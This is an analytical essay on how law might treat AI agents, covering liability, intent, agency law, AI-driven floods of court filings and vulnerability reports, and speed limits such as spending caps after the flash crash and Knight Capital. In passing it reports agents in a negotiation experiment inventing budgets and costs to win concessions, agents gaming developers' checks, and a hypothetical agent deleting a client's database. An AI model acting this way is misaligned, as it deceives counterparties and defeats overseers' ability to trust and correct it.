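The proposed rule would reverse the logic of a US decision about *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an AI-assisted picture that won first prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Its creator counted 624 rounds of prompts, but the Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it contained "inextricably merged, inseparable contributions" from human and machine. Under the proposed rule, a finding that the contributions were inseparable would help an applicant with good records.

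In patent law, the inventor would be the human who ran the AI-assisted search, checked the result and turned it into a working invention, even if the AI had the decisive idea. The applicant would have to disclose the AI's part. Congress would have to change the law, because US courts require the inventor to be a human who conceived the invention.

For injuries caused by AI, Mukherjee and Chang propose rules quite unlike those for people, who normally pay only if they were negligent. In high-impact or safety-critical fields, developers might be strictly liable, and organisations that deploy AI would face wider liability too. Companies could reduce what they owe by showing that they followed best practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. For widespread smaller harms, no-fault funds could pay the victims, much as the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program does in the United States.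 If a self-driving car hit a child whom no reasonable driver could have avoided, the family would get nothing under Abbott's version of equal treatment but might well be compensated under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal.

The two proposals have little in common except their vocabulary. Electronic-commerce law counted an email as a writing only if it served the same function as one, whereas Mukherjee and Chang do not require the AI's contribution to serve the same function as a human one. Their default is a rule for courts to apply when there is no further evidence of origin, and in tort it does not use a human standard at all.

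Mukherjee and Chang's premise is also more convincing for authorship than for accidents. Nobody may ever know who first thought of a phrase in a jointly drafted report. But if an agent deletes a client's database after an instruction to tidy up, the log may record exactly what happened, and a court can ask who should have prevented it without tracing the idea to its source. They want researchers to use logs and statistics to estimate how much humans and AI each contributed. The better that works, the fewer cases will need the default. They also describe a more conservative approach, which they develop in *Operational Agency* (2026). Courts would still look for fault, but would use an AI system's goals, predictive abilities and safety features as a proxy for the fault of the humans behind it.

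### If a human had done it

Some lawyers use the comparison with people for a different purpose, to tell AI agents what not to do. *Law-Following AI* proposes that developers design agents to refuse when their principals ask for something illegal. But the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the proposal, concedes that as things stand, telling AI agents to follow the law makes no more sense than telling cows to follow it. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares two ways of fixing this.

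The test under the fictive approach is whether the act would have been illegal if a human had done it. "That AI broke antitrust law" is then shorthand for "a human who did that would have broken antitrust law". Under the actual approach, the law imposes duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily giving them any rights, so the statement becomes literally true.

The fictive approach needs no new legal category and probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity. They can discuss whether the King of England's acts are lawful even though he may be safe from prosecution. Legislators have used the approach too. As the law professor Noam Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the most advanced AI models, both refer to the risk of a model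 doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if "committed by a human".

O'Keefe's main objection is that the comparison will become strained as agents grow less like people. Agents might soon:

- take in dozens of books a day and recall them perfectly
- keep memories that never fade
- copy themselves and delegate tasks to the copies
- work out almost perfectly what their copies are thinking
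- deal with hundreds of people at once
- erase their own memory
- let other models inspect their internal workings
- use tools that only AI agents can use
- communicate in artificial languages
- reason in internal representations instead of words

Judges and jurors would then have to decide whether an act would be legal for a human when no human could perform it.

Some items on the list are less troublesome than they look. Perfect recall, for instance, makes it easier to conclude that an agent had certain information. Erasing memory is harder to judge by comparison with a human. A person commits an offence by shredding documents to keep them from a court, but not by forgetting, and an agent that deletes its notes on a deal could be compared to either. A company may be a better model, since it can clear old files on a schedule but generally has to stop once it expects a lawsuit.

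O'Keefe also points out that the fictive approach cannot support rules meant only for AI agents. A human cannot break a law that requires agents to tell customers they are software, so there is no human conduct to compare. The approach is also awkward for new doctrines, such as one on when several instances of a model count as a single actor. Employer liability is another difficulty, because it requires that the employee committed a wrong, which is hard to establish for something that has no duties. O'Keefe accepts that courts could use the fiction there as well.

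Legislatures can also make AI-specific rules by putting the duty on the developer or deployer. For example, a statute can require a company to disclose that its chatbot is an AI. Duties on the agent itself add most when nobody supervises the individual act and the agent must decide alone whether to go ahead. Even then, these duties work only if the developer has trained the agent to comply or someone can impose a sanction that affects it. O'Keefe prefers the actual approach only "in some cases".

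### Intent without a mind

Murder and extortion depend on what the offender meant to do, so the Californian and New York wording raises the harder question of whether a court can apply a rule about intent to an AI agent.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. Liability in free-speech law, copyright and criminal law often depends on intention, so a company might escape it by giving the job to an AI. Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards. A court can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can apply a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Either way, the people and companies behind the program would be responsible.

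In the United States, for example, a politician who sues for defamation over a false story generally has to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents the story, perhaps nobody knew it was false. Under an objective standard, the court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to stop its system from inventing false stories. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest something like a safe harbour, in which a company that had put enough effort into reducing the risk of infringement would have a fair-use defence. Courts would then not have to examine every prompt and output.

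In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that this gives up on intent too soon, because courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed that he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay treat intent as a tool for deciding which promises bind, who deserves blame and which activities call for stricter duties, so the question is when treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional would serve those purposes.

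One proposal is to decide whether an AI agent's conduct counts as intentional by looking at five factors: how much the agent decides for itself, whether it persists when it meets obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct could count as intentional in a damages claim but not in a prosecution, because the answer can vary between areas of law.

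Gervais and Nay report two experiments in support, which the coding agent Claude Code largely designed and ran. In one, an AI agent had to build a web server with a login system despite missing software, blocked permissions, conflicting ports and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, it often changed its method but never its goal. It succeeded more often when it faced all four problems at once than when conditions were mild, apparently because the harder conditions led it to drop its first approach and start again. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached agreement every time. They also invented budget ceilings and costs to win concessions, without being told to.

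The server experiment is weaker evidence of purpose than Gervais and Nay suggest. The agent had a single task and no competing goal, so its persistence may show only that it followed instructions.

The invented budgets matter more. Fraud typically requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not care whether it is. Under Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard, a court would ask whether the company had taken proper care to prevent false claims. Gervais and Nay's approach would let the court treat the lie as intentional and attribute it to the company, as it would with a human negotiator. The difference is important because intentional wrongs bring broader liability, fewer defences and sometimes punitive damages. The human comparison seems apt here because the lie misleads the other side just as an employee's would, and the company keeps the gain. The comparison also removes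 the need to establish a programmer's state of mind, which the majority relied on in *Quoine*.

Two of the five factors fit less well. If nobody can explain a system's behaviour, or if its users are children, that may be a good reason to make its operator pay, but neither fact is relevant to whether the system acted on purpose. Strict liability would reach the same result more openly, because it doesn't require intent.

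Gervais and Nay do not extend this reasoning to criminal guilt. They would look at the people who released the software, since nobody can blame or punish software in a morally meaningful way. In American criminal law, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and deployers will find it harder to claim ignorance as evidence grows that agents persist and deceive. So "if committed by a human" can work as a description of what a model did, but deciding who is guilty takes a separate inquiry into human choices.

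### Tools, contractors and software limits

Deborah DeMott, the lead drafter of the standard American restatement of agency law (2006), objects to comparing AI agents to employees. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), she calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is the common-law agent of neither. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty, accepts the principal's control and can be liable for losses. Software is not a person and has no assets to pay for losses.

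Users are still responsible under this view, because people are responsible for their tools. DeMott also sees some use for the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds those who lead others to believe that somebody may act for them. It could protect a supplier who deals with a company's purchasing agent and cannot see the agent's instructions. Eliza Mik, who reviewed the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), doubts that the doctrine is needed if the software is a tool. The doctrine also may not fit, since a customer on a shop's website probably sees one business rather than a principal and an agent. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took much the same view of the airline's chatbot.

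DeMott warns that under full legal agency, a company might count as knowing everything that its AI agent had processed or could have inferred, because the law treats principals as knowing the relevant facts that their agents know. DeMott also thinks this could simplify litigation. Mik urges caution, because the doctrine was made for human brains, and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows" from the numbers that make it up. This objection is much weaker when the agent records what it has noticed in a log that a court can read.

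A compromise is to apply different rules to different ways of using an agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies ordinary product law when a person uses an agent purely as a tool. When a person and an agent plan something together, it draws on the rules for humans who act together, including the control test for independent contractors. It treats agents that deviate from their task on their own as a separate category. But one agent may fall into all three categories within a few hours, and a court would have to decide which one applied when the harm occurred.

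In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, call it a mistake to equate software agents with human agents. They use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that meets that specification. Kolt also draws on agency law in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), but Desai and Riedl find Kolt's remedies too vague for engineers to build.

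Desai and Riedl's answer relies largely on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. They discuss the fear that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. An employer can tell a human assistant not to do that, and can dismiss the assistant afterwards. A pizzeria's server can reject any order above a set size, regardless of what the agent is trying to do. Desai and Riedl say such controls are arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent.

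This is closer to the original method of functional equivalence than applying the human rule would be. It preserves the rule's purpose, which is to keep an agent within its authority, but achieves it by different means. The spending limit on the lamp purchase worked the same way.

But an API blocks only what someone thought to block. A social network's server, for example, handles a defamatory post like any other. To prevent such harms, Desai and Riedl rely on value alignment, training a model to behave in line with chosen values, and they think computer science can learn from agency law here. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses companies that give an agent secret instructions that conflict with what its user wants. Desai and Riedl would train agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law. This would make a duty written for human agents a design goal for AI agents,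 although training does not yet guarantee that an agent will meet it.

### Agents that obey every law

Kolt argues that even if training did work and every AI agent obeyed all the laws that apply to people, agents could still do serious harm, because legislators did not design those laws for actors with superhuman speed, scale and intelligence. Billions of agents might make rapid, small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. Kolt also cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find loopholes that humans might never notice.

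For example, anyone is allowed to book tables at ten restaurants for Saturday and cancel nine of them an hour before dinner, but few people bother. If every diner's agent did this, restaurants could not plan an evening, even though no agent would have broken a rule.

Kolt also presents the main counter-argument, that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which have superhuman capabilities. A corporation can outlive and outspend any individual, yet courts hold it to its contracts and make it pay for its negligence. When ordinary rules were not enough, legislators added others, such as competition law. Kolt describes the law's record with these entities as mixed, "to put it diplomatically".

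A better reply for defenders of equivalence is that Kolt's argument counts against applying the wording of human rules to agents, while functional equivalence starts from a rule's purpose. If free cancellation worked only because diners have limited patience, the rule can change for agents, perhaps by requiring a deposit. Kolt's argument also does not make it worthless for agents to obey existing laws. O'Keefe expects agents that follow them to be much safer than agents that do not, and also wants new laws specific to AI.

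Kolt draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system treat its rules as standards for their own conduct and do not obey only out of fear of penalties. An AI agent built on that model might follow the purpose of a law instead of exploiting its loopholes. Kolt calls this "a tall order", partly because AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy the measures their developers use to check them.

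The comparison with corporations breaks down in one important way, because until now every corporation has had to act through people, who cost money, get tired, refuse orders and sometimes go to the authorities. Those people limit what a company can do, even when the law would allow it to do more. Replacing them with AI agents removes much of that restraint without reducing the company's legal powers.

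## Scale: rules that rely on the effort of acting

Many legal rights depend on the effort it takes to use them. Anyone may comment on a proposed regulation, sue over an unpaid bill or ask a ministry for documents, but the office that has to respond may have staff for only a few thousand cases a year. Legislators rarely capped the number of cases because the time and trouble of writing to the office already kept it low. An AI agent can write these submissions for a few cents.

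### Costs that did the work of laws

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, called such obstacles "latent structural constraints". They are by-products of the technology of the day, unlike a fence, which somebody builds to keep people out. Nobody can see into a closed bag from across the street, so no legislature has had to forbid it. Similarly, the labour of collecting scattered records used to protect people's anonymity. Surden argued that society relies on these constraints much as it relies on law, usually without noticing, and that a new technology can remove them suddenly without any change to the statutes. Lawmakers should therefore ask which legal right they would have had to create without the constraint, and decide whether to create it now.

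The US Supreme Court protected a barrier of this kind in *Department of Justice v Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for one man's criminal record. Much of it was already public in courthouses or police stations, but the Court let the FBI withhold the compiled record because scattered files have a "practical obscurity" that a single computerised summary would destroy.

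In 2011, the law professor Orin Kerr described how judges tend to respond when technology changes how much effort an action takes. His "equilibrium-adjustment" theory concerns the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. Courts try to restore the earlier balance by tightening the rules when a new tool makes it much easier for the police to gather evidence, and loosening them when a new tool helps criminals hide. *Carpenter v United States* (2018) fits the theory. The police could always have followed a suspect for weeks, but they seldom did because it took so many officers. Phone location records made such tracking easy, and the Court began to require a warrant for them.

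The judges Kerr describes could reinterpret a constitutional text, but a court clerk or a volunteer software maintainer has nothing comparable. The theory also assumes that the old balance should be restored, which people dispute for some rights.

### How a small cost holds back a large number

Suppose a million people have the right to file a certain request, and its value to them is spread evenly from nothing to $10. People file if the request is worth more to them than the time and effort of filing it. If filing takes time and effort worth $9.90, about 10,000 people file. If an AI agent reduces that to 10 cents' worth, about 990,000 do, though nobody's rights have changed.

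The applicants together spend $99,000 in both cases, so their spending doesn't reveal a problem. But the office has 99 times as many requests to answer. If it can handle 10,000 a year, answering them all will take 99 years.

The average request is also worth less to the person who files it, $5.05 instead of $9.95. The effort of filing had screened out the requests that people cared about least. It screened poorly for merit, though, because how much a person cares does not determine whether the claim is valid, and an hour of paperwork is a greater burden for a parent with two jobs than for a retired lawyer.

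*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to lawsuits, where a person can hire a lawyer, sue alone or give up. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that drafting the documents takes effort worth $2,000, a lawyer costs $10,000, and the chance of winning is 20% alone and 50% with the lawyer. Suing alone then makes sense for claims worth between $10,000 and about $26,700. People with smaller claims give up, and people with larger ones hire the lawyer. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $200, the range widens to between $1,000 and about $32,700. Some of the people newly suing alone would otherwise have hired a lawyer, but others would not have sued at all.

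In both models, a person makes the comparison. Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that might go to court, for instance when a supplier fails to deliver data that an agent has bought. An agent instructed to recover every debt could sue over sums that no human would bother to pursue.

### Comments and concert tickets

Software swamped a public procedure well before AI agents existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had sent about 8.5 million in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal had used software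 to send 7.7 million under invented names.

Legally, the number of comments should not have mattered, because an agency has to consider the significant points that commenters raise, and a million copies of a point add nothing to it. But someone still has to find the new points among the copies, and politicians cite the totals anyway. Writing a letter took effort, so a letter had been decent evidence that its writer existed and cared. The fake comments of 2017 often repeated the same few templates, but a language model can word each one differently.

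Ticket-buying software does more direct harm, because a concert hall has a fixed number of seats and each one a reseller's bot takes is lost to somebody else. Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which forbids getting around the technical controls that enforce a seller's ticket limits or queue. The Act does not ban software itself, so an AI agent can lawfully buy two tickets for a fan, though it might still break the law if it defeats a test designed to keep bots out.

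The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act only in January 2021. In August 2025 it sued a Maryland ticket broker, alleging among other things that the company had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert. The limit was six tickets per customer, and the accounts averaged fewer than that.

### Courts

The US federal courts provide the best figures on what has happened since chatbots became widely available. For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. In fiscal 2025 the share reached 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts as a control, since few prisoners can use a chatbot. They estimated a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access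 to Justice in the Age of AI*, found the rise concentrated in types of case with formulaic documents and absent from more complex ones, as one would expect if drafting had become easier.

The total number of civil filings, however, rose by only 2.9% after the release of ChatGPT, according to *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), although cases from self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. The paperwork has grown much faster. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented plaintiffs were generating 158% more docket entries per court in the first 180 days than before AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and court staff have to process every entry. Cases with lawyers produced 23% more entries each, so law firms may also be using AI to file more, on a smaller scale.

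Cohen-Sasson also tried to identify the complaints that AI had helped to write, using features such as unusually even sentence lengths and vocabulary typical of chatbots. The method cannot prove that any one plaintiff used AI. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged ones had more legal citations than the rest, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%, counting only cases that had ended). A well-cited complaint was once evidence that somebody with legal training had thought the case worth the work. It is now much weaker evidence, and a judge has to read further to find out whether there is a case.

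### Reports of software flaws

Programmers who maintain free software have had the sharpest increase. Curl, a tool for moving data across the internet, has many billions of installations. Its lead developer wrote in September 2025 that its team of seven received three or four reports of security flaws each week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Over one weekend and the days after it in October 2026, about ten arrived each day (Stenberg's weekly newsletter, 24 October 2026), which is roughly twenty times the earlier rate.

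In 2025 many of the reports were junk, describing invented functions and crashes that had never happened. By April 2026 the junk had mostly stopped, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that described a real vulnerability at 15% to 16%, about the same as before AI. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. These plausible reports are harder to deal with than junk because better reports take longer to assess (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). The team can dismiss an invented function quickly but needs hours or days to assess a plausible report. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the repair is usually quick.

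A similar backlog has built up around Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gives security researchers its strongest models to look for flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, another 4,866 sent to maintainers, and 1,654 duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that total findings grew by nearly 12,000 in two months, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

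Those figures make the record look worse than it is. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, notes that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger also omits companies that quietly repair their own products. But even 629 is a small fraction of what the models have found. Anthropic has the same bottleneck. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

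### Why limits on volume leak

Since October 2026, curl has used a quota that limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, with or without AI. The quota works for contributors who keep the same name to build a reputation in the project, but it does little against people who are willing to change names. LWN reported that people Stenberg banned for sending AI-written reports could open a new account the next day. The ticket broker exploited the same weakness with 49 accounts. A quota therefore needs a reliable link between each agent and its principal. Even a perfect link would not help in the filing model, where 990,000 people file one request each.

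British freedom-of-information law lets a public authority refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, with the limit at £600 for central government. When estimating the cost, the authority can add together similar requests that arrive within 60 working days from people who appear to be acting in concert. But if thousands of people's agents independently come up with the same question, those people aren't acting in concert, so the authority may not be able to combine their requests.

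In the filing model, a fee can substitute for effort: adding $9.80 to the 10-cent cost brings the number of requests back to 10,000. But US federal courts already charge about $400 to file a civil case, and the surge happened anyway. Poor plaintiffs can ask the court to waive the fee, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which suggests that most of the additional plaintiffs paid. The fee would have to be much higher to hold them back, and it would hold back the poorest first.

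From 2013, Britain charged workers up to £1,200 to bring a claim such as unfair dismissal before an employment tribunal. Winners could generally expect an order that the employer repay the fee, so it worked much like a refundable deposit. The number of claims fell by about two thirds. The fees were partly meant to discourage weak cases, but the share of claims that succeeded fell slightly. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they stopped people from enforcing their rights.

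Deposits could also discourage useful reports of software flaws, because people who report flaws to unpaid volunteers are often doing the public a favour and may not bother if they have to put up money first. The team would also have to decide which reports deserve a refund, which is the work it has no time for. Curl tried removing the reward for reporting instead of charging a fee. It stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026, and within days Stenberg thought that this might not make much difference. By April the rate of reports was about double that of 2025.

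Merging duplicates works best where the recipient has to answer arguments rather than individual people. An agency can reply once to a point that a million commenters have made, but a court cannot do this with a thousand tenants whose agents have produced almost identical complaints, because each tenant has a different landlord, lease and leaking roof. Two reports of the same software flaw need only one repair, but someone has to understand both reports to see that they match. The curl project now receives long, detailed duplicates from people who run the same AI tools on the same code.

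Another idea is proof of personhood, a digital credential showing that a unique human is behind an account, without revealing who it is. It would have stopped the college student with the invented names and made it much harder to send comments in the names of people who had never agreed to them. But people can lend or sell a credential, and some lack the phone or identity document needed to get one. A security company that reports flaws could not get one, because it is not a person. A credential also does not reduce volume when every request comes from a real human who wants it made, as with all the applicants in the filing model.

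The remaining option is to have AI agents read the requests that other agents write, which might also take little effort. AI can sort and summarise requests, but it has been less reliable at judging whether a bug is dangerous, which is the judgement that matters most to maintainers. Anthropic's new scanning service lets projects ask for a scan and do the checking themselves. VulnCheck says that, of 34 reports curl received from Anthropic and published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

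Repairs are not safe to automate either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from mid-2026 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better. In court, however, better models would not be enough, because a plaintiff has a right to a decision by a judge. A judge who adopts a machine's summary of 300 filings without reading the filings has not really given one.

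### The claims people were too busy to make

Much of the extra volume consists of things that people were always entitled to say. If filings used to be low because ordinary people lacked the time, money or education to file, then making filing harder again would also restore that unfairness.

The objection is strongest for software. Curl's mid-October release came with 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026. The flaws would have been there even if nobody had reported them, and attackers can use the same tools. When people tell Stenberg to ignore the "slop", he replies that the reports are mostly accurate and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed (*ignore the slop* gives his full answer). He could not dismiss even the minor ones, because under the international scheme for numbering vulnerabilities, someone else can issue the number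 if the project refuses.

The evidence for courts is less clear. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others, so a few obsessive litigants do not explain the increase. But these plaintiffs still win very rarely, Joshua Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, and Levy doubts whether people have gained much real access to justice. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets the same research more hopefully, as a hint that AI is helping people get to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson calls the gain "access to drafting", but adds that being heard has value in itself, and that if the success rate holds steady, more cases mean more people win.

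A high dismissal rate does not prove that the claims were bad, either, because judges also dismiss good claims that plaintiffs have presented badly. The British tribunal fees are a reason not to assume that a barrier mainly keeps out the undeserving.

Surden observed that the effort of acting prevents harmless and useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. When that effort disappears, lawmakers can replace it with a rule aimed only at the harm. Ticket resellers take concert seats from fans, so a strict limit per buyer makes sense and nobody loses a right. With public comments, the harm is mostly impersonation, which a law can forbid without limiting the number of genuine comments. Lawsuits and flaw reports are different because each valid one deserves an answer, and the people who read them have limited time.

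Most of the remedies try to make writing take effort again, but reading can also be made easier. A standard court form puts the facts where the clerk expects them, and Stenberg would like every report to open with a short paragraph by a human. Curl has also opened some of the reading to outsiders. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and has kept only the serious ones private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Secrecy is meant to keep a dangerous flaw from attackers until a fix is ready, and over 90% of the reports in recent years were about less serious flaws. Public reporting does not reduce the work, but it lets outsiders share it. It also gives attackers slightly longer to look at the minor flaws, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

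## Speed: rules that rely on time to intervene

An office with enough staff to answer every request may still be too slow to stop a mistake. Many rules let people act without permission and rely on someone else to step in if things go wrong. This works because people usually act slowly enough for a manager, a bank or a judge to stop them in time.

### Rules that need a head start

An employer can normally review a purchasing clerk's orders on Fridays instead of approving each one in advance, because a clerk can place only so many bad orders in a week. Warnings also rely on harm building up slowly. A contract may give a supplier thirty days to fix a breach before the customer can cancel, on the assumption that little more will go wrong in that time.

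American law lets customers stop payment on a cheque if they tell the bank early enough to give it "a reasonable opportunity to act". This right is useful because cheques take time to clear, but an instant transfer is complete before the customer can stop it. The statutory right to undo a mistake made on a seller's website also relies on the buyer noticing the mistake promptly.

In an emergency, a US federal judge can quickly order someone to stop what they are doing for up to 14 days, without hearing their side first. But the victim has to discover the harm, find a lawyer and get to the judge, which takes hours at best.

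Flexible standards work better than fixed periods when agents act quickly. If the law requires employers to take reasonable care in supervising whoever works for them, a court can decide that reasonable care over a very fast AI agent includes an automatic spending limit. The rule written for humans then applies without amendment. This is a good argument for equivalence of actors, although an employer may learn what reasonable care required only after the money is lost.

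### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the loss before anyone intervenes:

loss = actions per second × value per action × seconds to detection

Suppose an AI agent wrongly places two $50 orders a second and nobody notices for ten minutes. The loss is 2 × $50 × 600, or $60,000. A person making the same mistake at one order every two minutes would place five orders in that time and lose $250. To keep the agent's loss down to $250, a supervisor would have to catch the mistake within two and a half seconds.

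The formula assumes that the whole value of each order is lost and that the agent stops the moment somebody detects the problem. In practice, someone also has to decide on a response and carry it out, so the formula should count the seconds until the agent's last wrongful act.

A spending cap gets rid of the dependence on time. Before each order, the payment software adds the price to what the agent has already spent, and refuses the order if the total would exceed the cap. With a cap of $500, the agent in the example can place ten orders:

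| Time until someone stops the agent | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $500 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $500 | $500 |
| 35 seconds | $3,500 | $500 |
| 10 minutes | $60,000 | $500 |
| 1 hour | $360,000 | $500 |

The check has to come before the act. A report every evening on what the agent has spent is only a faster way of detecting the loss. The software also has to set the money aside before it releases an order, because two orders sent at the same instant could otherwise both pass against the same remaining balance. And a cap of $500 an hour is weaker than it sounds: the loss starts growing with time again, though slowly. (A separate cap for each copy of an agent does not limit what many copies lose by failing together.)

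### Two crashes

Securities regulators were the first to stop relying on rules designed for human speed, after software had made trading too fast for any supervisor to follow.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated this "flash crash". Their staff published the main findings on 30 September 2010, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gathers the official documents.

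According to those findings, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell a fixed share of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though there was little real demand. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas the same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time.

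Another piece of software halted the fall in the futures. At 28 seconds past 2.45 pm, the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised. Five seconds is too short for people to convene a meeting or finish a phone call. The investor's program kept selling until 2.51, when the market was already rising.

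Individual shares kept falling, partly because nobody had coordinated the safeguards. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies, but CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, noted that orders went to other trading venues. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold there for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

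People still dispute how much the one large sale explains. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Either way, the damage was done before a human could have worked out what was happening.

Knight Capital's failure two years later is simpler, because one company's software caused it. The SEC (2013) found that in 2005 staff at Knight, a large American broker, had moved a section of code and broken an old function that they no longer meant to use but had left in the system. In late July 2012 they installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customers' orders set off the old function. It could not recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

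In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It bought and sold over 397 million shares. When it stopped, it had bet about $3.5 billion on 80 stocks rising and $3.15 billion on 74 others falling, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

In terms of the formula, Knight placed about 1,500 orders a second for 2,700 seconds and lost an average of $115 per order, so every minute of delay cost about $10 million.

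Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. While orders were still going out, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old function on those servers too. People under pressure need time to diagnose a fault as well as to notice it.

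### Rules for machines that trade

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, so customers cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

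The rule applies equally to orders typed by people and orders generated by programs, but it holds everyone to a standard that only a machine can meet, because no human could check thousands of orders a second. This reverses the direction of equivalence, since human traders now work under a safeguard designed for software.

Knight's disaster happened while the rule was in force. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the company had a tool for monitoring its risk but had not linked it to the system that sent orders, so trading did not stop when the firm passed its own limits. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case shows why a limit has to be part of the path each order takes, because a limit on a separate screen needs a person to watch it.

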